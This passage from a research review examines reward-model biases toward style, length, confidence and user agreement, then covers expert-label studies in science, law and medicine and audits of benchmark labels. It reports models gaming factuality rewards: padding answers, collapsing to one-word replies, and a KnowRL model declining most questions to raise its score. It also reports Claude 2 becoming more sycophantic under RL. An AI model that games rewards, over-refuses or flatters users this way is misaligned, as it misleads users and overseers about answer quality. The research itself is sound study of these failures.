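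GPT-4o then rewrote every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine combinations, which fall into three groups. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy group, the styles match in the Normal group, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard group.

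If correctness adds c to a reward model's score and a richer style adds s, the correct answer leads by c + s on an Easy pair, c on a Normal pair and c − s on a Hard pair. Normal accuracy therefore measures how well a model detects errors, and the drop from Easy to Hard measures how much style affects its scores. A model that scored answers only on style would get every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong.

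Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in 2024, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On Hard pairs in mathematics and code, it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it gave the wrong answer a higher reward in more than two-thirds of those pairs.

Newer models do far better. The table gives results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper by the developers of the model series that led on both halves of PPE.

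| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

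The best of them loses only about four points between Easy and Hard. Its Normal score is also about 20 points higher than those of most older models, so it detects more errors and is less influenced by style. The underlying model matters a great deal. The Qwen and Llama versions with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but their scores on Hard pairs differ by 16 points.

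Better labels probably contributed to this progress. The Skywork team compared three ways for people to check the training pairs, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, which is roughly how most crowd labels are collected, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and language models, the gain was 3.2 points.

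Progress is less clear in code. *RightDiff* compares 16 reward models and LLM judges, not including the Skywork-V2 series. None scored above 67% on code averaged over all style combinations, whereas several scored above 90% on safety.

### Reducing the pull of style

In public preference datasets, the longer answer wins 56 to 63% of the time, according to earlier research cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models trained on such data develop a strong link between length and score from this modest imbalance. A likely reason is that length is visible in every pair, while many errors are hard to detect. When a model can't detect which answer is right, scoring the longer one higher still lowers its training loss.

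Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a public Skywork dataset and estimated how much each training pair affected its results in the three RM-Bench groups. They then reweighted the pairs to favour Hard accuracy over Easy accuracy and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and Normal accuracy barely moved. The new model relied less on style but was no better at finding mistakes. They had also used RM-Bench to guide their choice of weights, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tests. *SteerRM* (2026) instead suppresses features linked to formatting inside an already trained reward model. On one model, this raised accuracy by 10.3 points on Hard pairs and lowered it by 5.5 on Easy pairs, again with almost no change on Normal pairs.

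A high Hard score can also come from a preference for short answers, because the wrong answer in a Hard pair is always the longer or more heavily formatted one. In the first RM-Bench results, the language model SOLAR-10.7B scored 69.4% on Hard pairs, the highest of the leading models, but only 57.5% on Easy ones. Fein and colleagues found the same tendency in several recent reward models. They took school mathematics problems whose correct and incorrect answers were both about 180 words long, and had a language model lengthen the correct ones to about 480. These reward models then chose the correct answer less often, although its content was still right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such side effects are to be expected, because reward models rely on several surface features that correlate with quality, and correcting for one makes them rely more on others.

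### Confident wording

Expressing high confidence can also make a wrong answer more appealing. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding confidence ratings to the end of otherwise identical answers, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Both models in the main test, ArmoRM and a Tulu model, consistently scored an answer higher when it had a high rating, whether the answer was good or bad. They also picked the worse answer in a pair much more often when it had a high rating and the better one had a low rating than when neither was rated.

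Comparing only high and low confidence can't show whether reward models favor certainty or penalize doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also includes plain statements, which had the highest average score, 4.03. Statements with phrases that stress certainty averaged 0.82, and statements with hedges averaged −1.86. In the preference datasets that the researchers examined, human choices showed a bias against hedges but no preference for emphatic wording, so the heavy penalty on doubt could come from the raters. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd raters also miss more errors in assertive answers, which would give a confident mistake an additional advantage.

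Penalizing hedges does harm when it makes a reward model prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, but not when both answers are correct, since the direct one is then more useful. To test for the harmful case, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and left the wrong answer direct. The accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one.

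The same team then tried to remove the penalty on hedging. They averaged each model's internal representations of hedged answers and of direct ones, and removed the difference between the two averages before the model calculated its score. Each model still scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions it had originally got right, but scored hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. The models' representations therefore contained some information about whether an answer was likely to be correct, which the general penalty on doubt had hidden. Like the effect of asking Claude 2's reward model for truthful answers, this suggests that a reward model can represent more about correctness than its scores show.

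### Agreement in ordinary preference data

Experiments like these measure how a reward model handles an appealing falsehood, but not how often it encounters one. If such pairs made up 1% of a test and a reward model failed on 45% of them, those failures would lower its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Some constructed tests also select for failure. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly rewords both answers until the reward model's preference flips. A flip proves that a harmful rewording exists, but not how common such rewordings are.

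*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people choose in ordinary comparisons. It uses three datasets: HH-RLHF from Bai and colleagues, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. A language model classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or other, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

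Earlier studies of agreement often did not distinguish between valid and invalid claims. If a user says something true, an answer that agrees is correct, and a rater who prefers it has made no mistake. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user. For two kinds of claim, the last two columns give the margin, which is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

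| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more (%) | Equal (%) | Agrees less (%) | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is small, and in HH-RLHF much of it appears where agreement is justified. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users preferred agreement most strongly when they were wrong on a moral or personal matter. These users were voting on replies to their own messages, so they may have been defending their own views, whereas HH-RLHF workers were only asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their kinds of users and questions, so the difference in roles may not fully explain the result.

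A weak and mostly justified preference can still mislead a reward model. Excluding ties, a rule that always picks the more agreeable answer would match people's choices in about 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is close to the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins, and reward models are known to exaggerate the preference for length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a reward model trained on their choices may still learn a general link between agreement and reward. They analysed only people's choices, not reward models trained on them, but the results with wrong suggestions are what one would expect if reward models had learned such a link.

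Even if appealing falsehoods are rare in ordinary data, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning could make them more common because they favor high-scoring answers. Choosing the best of 4,096 answers doesn't test this, because the language model was told to be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues also found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes about poems more often, though it was already sycophantic when the training began. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made this repetition less frequent, so the effect depends on the optimization method.

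### Rewards that check facts

One way to avoid rewarding answers for their appeal is to replace people's preferences with a check of the facts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five different training methods that do this, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then applied all five methods to the same Llama model and tested it on biographies, requests for factual information and two sets of short questions. Apart from two results on the longer texts, no method significantly improved on the original model.

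The rewards turned out to favour things other than truth. One method, FactGRPO, splits an answer into T separate claims, counts the S claims that search results support, and bases the main part of its reward on

S / (1 + T)

One formula divides the number of true claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a longer answer can score higher without being more accurate. If 80% of the claims are true, an answer with five claims earns 4/6, or 0.67, while one with 50 claims earns 40/51, or 0.78. The formula also gives full credit for true but irrelevant statements, and 36% of the biographies that the trained model wrote contained such statements. Another method, FAITH, accepts any reply that appears within the reference answer, and models trained with it shortened their answers to a single word, even when asked for a long text. A third, KnowRL, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining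 to answer and −1 for a mistake. Its released model declined most of the questions in one test, and the model's score rose because the scoring excluded refusals.

The FactGRPO run used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so it doesn't rule out that the full method works. But the flaws in the rewards don't depend on the amount of training, and they affect how to interpret the tests on style. None of these rewards was trained on crowd raters' choices between answers, yet they still credited length or brevity. A reward model that favours long answers may have learned this preference from its raters, but the preference alone doesn't prove that the model predicts approval. Any scoring method that measures truth imperfectly can reward something easier to measure instead.

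A simpler reward may be harder to exploit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) scored an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicted the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Additional true claims did not raise the score. In long answers from a Qwen model, the share of false claims fell by 39.3%, and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Training with a graded factuality score also reduced false claims, but it lowered the model's results on a general test of helpfulness by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. An evasive answer contradicts nothing, so the all-or-nothing reward alone would favour saying very little. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

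## Expert judgement in science, medicine and law

A specialist's judgement is the usual standard for whether a research idea is worth pursuing or a legal memo would satisfy a senior lawyer, because no program can check these things. The best public reward models did little or no better than chance at predicting which research ideas scientists would rate higher. They did much better on Chinese law, where most questions come with a reference answer. Training on scientists' own ratings makes up a good part of the shortfall, but the resulting model predicts what those scientists favour, and they may be wrong. None of the main studies collected crowd labels on the same material, so they can't show whether a reward model agrees with the crowd or the experts when the two differ.

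### Turning scientists' ratings into pairs

In the largest of these studies, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged AI-written hypotheses based on their own recent papers. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and social science. A language model summarised each paper's background and the puzzle it addressed, and separately extracted the paper's hypotheses. The researchers discarded summaries that gave those hypotheses away, then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from the remaining summaries alone.

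Each author received five clearly different AI hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated how willing they would be to adopt each idea. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, but some dropped out before rating anything. The 25,139 sets of ratings come from 5,259 people.

Nobody tested the hypotheses, so a probability rating is an informed guess by an author who knows the puzzle as well as almost anyone but already has a view on it.

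One scientist's 6 may mean the same as another's 8, so Bao and colleagues compared only ideas rated by the same scientist. If a scientist rated five ideas 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 for novelty, the researchers kept only the four pairs of neighbours (9 and 7, 7 and 6, 6 and 4, 4 and 2) out of ten, because the order of the other six follows from them. When they trained on all the pairs, the model reached nearly 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new pairs. They also removed ties and held out 5,000 pairs for testing. Keeping only neighbours makes the test harder because it leaves out easy comparisons, such as the best idea against the worst.

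### Public reward models on research ideas

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the idea the scientist had rated higher. The researchers trained the models in the last two rows on scientists' ratings and tested them within one field.

| Model | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 53 | 55 | 49 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 53 | 51 |
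| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 51 | 51 | 47 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating ideas one at a time | 41 | 55 | 43 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing two ideas | 59 | 61 | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1, comparing two ideas | 56 | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing two ideas | 58 | 60 | 53 |
| Qwen3-14B trained on biology ratings | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Qwen3-14B trained on social science ratings | 62 | 67 | 64 |

If each figure for the public models is based on all 5,000 pairs, its margin of error is about 1.4 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which led on both halves of PPE, is therefore slightly better than chance on feasibility and probability, but not on novelty.

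LLM judges that rated ideas one at a time often gave both ideas in a pair the same middling rating. The test contained no ties, so equal ratings always counted as an error, and the low scores of o4-mini Deep Research in this setup don't necessarily mean that it preferred the wrong ideas. Judges that had to choose between two ideas did better, but their choices changed considerably when the researchers swapped the order of the ideas or asked which was worse instead of which was better, so some of the improvement may come from the wording.

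Missing facts probably don't fully explain why the LLM judges' ratings differed from the scientists'. The o4-mini judge could search the literature and had the scientists' definitions and rating scale, yet no LLM judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of the three qualities.

Different criteria probably explain more of the disagreement. When Bao and colleagues trained a model on novelty ratings alone, it picked the more novel idea in 62% of medical pairs, but the more feasible one in only 41% and the more probable one in 44%. Scientists therefore tend to rate the ideas they find novel as less feasible and less likely to be true. A public reward model has learned a general notion of a good answer, which can't match all three ratings when they conflict.

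The kind of text may matter too. These reward models learned from chatbot answers, which differ in length, formatting and obvious mistakes. The hypotheses are typically one to three sentences long, which leaves a reward model little to judge except the idea. The experiment doesn't vary the kind of text, so it can't separate this cause from the difference in criteria.

### What training on scientists' ratings recovers

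The retrained models used the Bradley–Terry formula with a margin that grew with the difference between two ratings. The retrained model scored 9 to 20 points higher in biology than the best public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored across all fields. Much of what the models learned seems to apply to several fields. In chemistry, which had few ratings, a model trained on all fields scored 63% on novelty and 59% on feasibility, compared with 60% and 48% for a model trained on chemistry alone.

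Bao and colleagues compare these results with a 61% agreement rate between human reviewers. They calculated that rate from 26,731 conference submissions, mostly in computer science, by checking how often a second reviewer agreed with a first about which of two papers was better. The two papers usually had different first reviewers, so a harsh reviewer could reverse a comparison. Two people who had each read both papers would probably agree more often. The researchers therefore treat 61% as a minimum for a reliable model. The figure comes from finished papers rather than short hypotheses, and no second scientist rated the same ideas, so the study can't show whether the trained models predict a scientist's ratings as well as a colleague would.

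The trained models' prompts also included the hypotheses of the scientist whose ratings they were predicting. This was useful because scientists rated AI ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. A model could use this pattern by measuring similarity, without understanding the science. The study's simple novelty measures compare an idea with the puzzle, not with the scientist's hypotheses, so they don't show how well this shortcut would work. Adding the hypotheses to LLM judges' prompts usually helped only slightly, but those judges had no training examples from which to learn how similarity affects each rating.

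This preference isn't necessarily an error, because scientists may have good evidence for their own hypotheses, which would make a similar idea more likely to be true. But they were still more willing to adopt similar ideas after the researchers accounted for all three quality ratings. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to adopt AI ideas, even though both groups rated the quality of those ideas about the same. A reward model trained on willingness to adopt would therefore learn something besides the experts' view of quality.

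### Shared and individual taste

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, took the opposite approach and collected many ratings from a few judges. Five language models wrote 2,000 ideas for 400 real research requests. Two researchers with PhD-level training rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it, and three language models scored the same ideas on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The team trained a separate reward model on each judge's ratings, starting from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how accurately each reward model predicted the two researchers' preferences on 80 requests held out from training.

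| Source of the training ratings | Researcher 1's preferences | Researcher 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.8 |

The labels can explain these differences more easily than missing knowledge or unfamiliar text can, since the underlying model and the ideas were the same throughout. Ratings from the other researcher were almost as useful as the researcher's own, while those from Claude Haiku produced a model close to chance. However, the language models were asked to score separate qualities, while the researchers were asked how much they liked an idea. The reward models trained on the language models' scores also read a literature review that the others did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from the instructions and the extra text.

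Eighty requests with five ideas each give at most 800 pairs, so the two-point advantage of Researcher 1's own ratings could easily be due to chance. The five-point advantage for Researcher 2 is better evidence of individual taste. But two people are too few to show how similar researchers' preferences usually are.

These accuracies are well above those of Bao and colleagues, even though the prompts did not include the researchers' own hypotheses. Each reward model learned from about 1,600 ratings by one person, whereas a scientist in the larger study rated at most five ideas. The pairs were probably also easier, because they included ideas far apart in a researcher's ranking, written by models ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. A reward model could pick many winners by recognising the stronger models' writing.

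Gu and colleagues allowed for this problem when they used the reward models to train an idea generator. Another language model first rewrote each idea in neutral wording, so that persuasive prose alone would not raise its score. The researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs and 17 of 30, both too close to half to rule out chance.

### Legal answers with a reference

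Law has more definite answers than research planning does, and reward models do better there. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers about Chinese law. The tasks include reciting statutes, predicting criminal sentences and drafting indictments, and each has a reference answer. About 30 language models wrote the candidate answers.

To create the labels, annotators with legal knowledge used the reference answer to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the answers against the rubric for most tasks, and simple rules scored them for a few others. For example, a predicted prison sentence lost one point for each month it differed from the real one. Five master's students in law checked pairs whose scores differed clearly, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the student agreed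 with the automatic choice. Each gold label therefore reflects agreement between a scoring system and a law student, rather than a practising lawyer's opinion.

The table gives accuracy overall and on each kind of task.

| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decisions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (LLM judge) | 86.9 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
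| GPT-5.5 (LLM judge) | 83.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.1 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (LLM judge) | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| LegalOne-8B (LLM judge) | 74.7 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9 | 68.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 63.7 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 62.6 | 58.8 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 50.0 |

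Claude Opus 4.7 probably scores near the maximum these labels allow. When people relabeled 5% of the pairs without seeing the original labels, two annotators agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. This figure is rough because the check covered fewer than 70 pairs.

Huang and colleagues conclude that general language models are the most robust judges and that specially trained reward models transfer less reliably to law. But the leading judges are far larger than the reward models they tested, which have at most 8 billion parameters. At equal size, Skywork's Qwen-based reward model beats Qwen3-8B, used as a judge, by more than two points, and its Llama-based one beats the corresponding Llama judge by more than three. Training on general preferences therefore seems to have helped the reward models judge legal answers, though not enough to make up for a much smaller underlying model.

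Results from the two Skywork models also suggest that knowledge matters. Both were trained on the same preference pairs, and the Llama version scored far higher on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, but it trails the Qwen version by seven points on Chinese law. Qwen's stronger grounding in Chinese is a likely reason, though the comparison can't separate knowledge of the language from knowledge of the law.

Showing the judges the reference answer gives a more direct test. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.1%, gaining 14 points on knowledge and 12 on understanding but only three on writing. This suggests that missing information caused many of its errors on questions with definite answers. But the annotators had used the same reference answers to write the rubrics, so the answers also indicated the criteria behind the labels.

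On writing tasks, different criteria or unfamiliar text are more plausible causes. LegalOne-8B, a model trained for legal work, beats Qwen3-8B by seven points on knowledge but trails it by 16 on writing. The writing prompts include long case materials, and a good pleading has to follow professional conventions as well as state the law correctly. The writing scores are based on only 124 pairs and have margins of error of about seven to nine points, but LegalOne's weakness on writing is too large to dismiss.

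Retraining recovered less in law than in science. The researchers built 39,000 pairs from legal exams and other legal data, using GPT-5.2 to score answers against reference answers. A scalar reward model trained on these pairs from Qwen3-8B scored 73.0%, below the 75.7% the original model scored as a judge. A generative version reached 79.0%. Showing the original model the reference answers raised its score to 82.3%. These results are weak evidence about the value of specialists' labels, because GPT-5.2 labelled the training pairs. But legal subject matter alone doesn't guarantee a higher score, since Skywork's Qwen-based model scored 78.1% after training on general preferences.

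### What lawyers and doctors reward

Specialists may use different criteria when comparing answers than when grading each one separately. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 tasks typical of a large commercial law firm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. Each lawyer compared answers in pairs on some tasks and used a rubric written by legal experts to score answers on others.

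In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but their rubric scores ranked it higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The two answers received equal points on about three-quarters of individual rubric criteria. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

However, the intended quality is only what the researchers asked Claude to produce, and the answers meant to be better were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality answer to reverse the length difference. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for higher-quality answers was associated with length. If that share applied to all the comparisons, length would account for about 11 of the 17 points above 50%. Some of the preference for length may be sound, since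 a longer memo can cover more exceptions.

The lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues in 66% of comparisons, although they were usually reading different versions of the answers. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, also favoured the higher-quality answers, but its ranking of the three quality levels on each task had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the lawyers' ranking, compared with 0.61 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. With only three levels per task, a single reversal changes the correlation a lot, so the smaller model isn't necessarily the better judge. The study did not test trained reward models.

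Clinicians' preferences are also only partly about accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers from −2 to 2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other criteria. The study tests the clinicians' consistency, not a reward model or an LLM judge.

On the 5,168 comparisons with the most complete data, clinicians rarely chose an answer that they themselves had scored as less accurate (2.1%) or more harmful (4.0%). But the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other in 39% of cases, and no less harmful in 46%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their figures can also be read more favourably, because when a clinician scored one answer as more accurate, they preferred it about 97% of the time (61.0 / 63.1), and the corresponding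 figure for harmlessness is about 93%. Most of the remaining choices were between answers that the clinician considered equally accurate or equally safe, so the preference must have depended on something else. The same person gave the preference and the scores, so a favourable overall impression may have raised both and made them look more consistent.

Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The researchers call the first three surface features, but completeness is hardly superficial in medicine, where an answer that omits a warning sign can be dangerous. If a reward model were trained on such choices, few of its labels would contradict the clinician's view of the facts, but many would provide no information about accuracy.

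### Automatic graders in medicine

*CLR-voyance* (2026), which concerns decisions about hospital patients, tests five preference models on pairs of answers where two clinicians agreed on which was better. Two of these models, Qwen3-32B and the medical model MedGemma-27B, are language models acting as judges. Adding five clinician-labelled examples to their prompts did not help. The models may have lacked medical knowledge, or five examples may have been too few to convey the clinicians' criteria.

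*Med-RewardBench* (2025) tests both reward models and judges on questions about medical images. Physicians compare the answers using a written guideline. The benchmark separates accuracy from relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity and responsiveness. A single overall preference would not show which of these a grader fails to detect.

Rubrics can state a doctor's criteria explicitly, but writing one for every question is expensive. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose criteria for each medical question and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, rated them as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model. An LLM judge then gave a trained model's answer +1 for each criterion it met, 0 for each it missed and −1 for each it got wrong. This scale distinguishes failing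 to mention a drug interaction from denying that it exists, which a yes-or-no score would treat the same.

After training with this reward, a small Qwen model rose from 6.3 to 39.0 on HealthBench-Hard, where GPT-4.1 grades answers against criteria written by physicians. On five medical tests with set answers, its average rose only from 53.9% to 54.3%. The training apparently taught the model to write answers that meet more of a physician's criteria without adding much medical knowledge. The study's experts rated the criteria but not the judge's verdicts, so the study doesn't show that the judge applied the criteria as a doctor would.

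### Experts who check the reasoning

Specialists can also catch mistakes in answers that pass a mechanical check. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered subject experts $250 an hour to work on *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test with 5,211 pairs of answers to questions about images. The experts covered mathematics and 30 college subjects, including medicine, business and the humanities.

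A single language model wrote ten answers to each subject question, and the researchers selected one with the correct final answer and one without. Using the same model for both reduced differences in style. The experts then read the reasoning behind the correct answer and found flaws so often that the researchers discarded 40% of the samples. The same thing happened in mathematics. Labels based only on the final answer would have counted all of these flawed solutions as good.

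The researchers also separated correctness from preference. On general questions, such as requests to describe a picture in detail, three annotators first judged whether each answer was correct, and then which was better. Pairs with only one correct answer tested correctness, while pairs in which both answers were correct or both were wrong tested preference. Most other studies of specialists' choices don't separate the two.

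The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72% overall. Both are 2024 vision-language models used as judges rather than trained reward models, and current judges may do better. Most of the models Yasunaga and colleagues tested did poorly on safety and on reasoning, which includes code. Misreading images could cause some of these errors, because a judge that misreads a graph can reject a correct solution even if it can do the mathematics and applies the expert's standards.

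## How reliable the gold labels are

When a reward model disagrees with a gold label, the label may be wrong. Audits suggest that most labels in popular benchmarks are correct, but that errors are concentrated in a few places, including the RM-Bench chat pairs that compare a short correct answer with a detailed wrong one. In mental health care, where no test can show which answer is right, psychiatrists disagreed so much that a reward model's score could depend heavily on which of them supplied the labels.

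### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels without rereading every question. They collected answers from 114 models, including six reward models, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. These included RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Item response theory, a method from the study of exams, uses the pattern of answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker models do, so a label is suspect if they are less likely to match it.

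The method fits a curve to each item:

P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The curve runs from c, the chance that a very weak model matches the label, to d, the chance that a very strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fit the answers better. A hard item with a correct label should not be flagged, because the best models still match its label more often than the rest.

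They set aside 1,822 items, mostly because every general language model had given the same answer, and flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and classify each label as correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged labels were wrong. Of all 874, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% is about 550 items, so the method misses many doubtful labels.

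The precision figures depend on GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but this can't rule out mistakes that strong models share. The researchers read the most strongly flagged items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a label when the item had no clear answer. They also treated six flagged GPQA questions as false alarms, because experts had written and validated them. On such questions, weak models guess while stronger ones choose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong label.

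### Where the errors come from

The share of flagged items varies widely with the subject and the way the benchmark's builders made the labels.

| Part of the benchmark | Source of the label | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat, Hard | Planted errors, checked by people | 32 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Program | 21 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Answer key of an earlier test | 14 |
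| RM-Bench, code, Hard | Unit tests | 12 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Agreement between two language models | 10 |
| GPQA | Experts | 4 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics, Hard | Known results | 3 |

Most of the errors Land and Bikel found come from mechanical rules for building or checking the pairs. In one RM-Bench pair, a user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labelled better only restates the task in one sentence, while the one labelled worse contains a working program. In another case, a JavaScript function was supposed to return two counts, but the version labelled correct returns only one, an error the unit tests evidently missed. In the precise-instructions part of *RewardBench 2*, one prompt requires ten palindromes of at least five letters, and none of the four answers contains ten valid ones.

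Other errors come from older benchmarks. A JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but the question's source, MMLU-Pro, marks 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench copied this answer key and paired an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7, so both answers are wrong.

Some items have no best answer. One RewardBench pair consists of two slogans for an environmental charity, "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" and a more poetic one about nature's symphony, and choosing between them is a matter of taste.

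Whether a label is right can also depend on what it is supposed to measure, as one of the RM-Bench chat items shows. A user asks why time can seem to slow down in dangerous situations. The answer labelled better lists six factors in one sentence. The other explains each factor but has a wrong heading, "Reduced awareness" instead of "Heightened". All 108 general language models preferred the longer answer, and Land and Bikel call the label wrong. But the label is wrong only if it is meant to identify the more helpful answer, since it correctly records which answer contains a factual error.

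A reward model that fails on a Hard chat pair may therefore have judged reasonably rather than been misled by style. But in mathematics and code, the best reward model of 2024 chose the correct answer in less than a third of Hard pairs, and too few of those labels are suspect to explain such low scores.

The flagged labels also roughly limit how high a sound judge should score. If the four RM-Bench subjects count equally, about 12% of Hard pairs have flagged labels. A judge that rejected all of these labels and was right on every other pair would score about 88%. The best Skywork-V2 model scored 93.5%, so it must agree with nearly half of the flagged labels, although some of those may be correct.

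### Reward models on the flagged items

Land and Bikel also compared each model's ability on each benchmark with its own average. The six reward models did better than their averages on preference benchmarks, especially *RewardBench 2* and the safety part of RM-Bench. They did worse on multiple-choice versions of two mathematics tests. The differences were usually 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across all models.

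The researchers describe this as reward models specialising in stylistic preference over factual knowledge, but the test format could also explain it. General language models could write out a justification before choosing an option. Reward models scored each option as if it were a chatbot's whole reply, so they had to score a bare number or formula, even though they were trained mostly on full answers. A reward model might recognise a correct worked solution and still do badly on this task.

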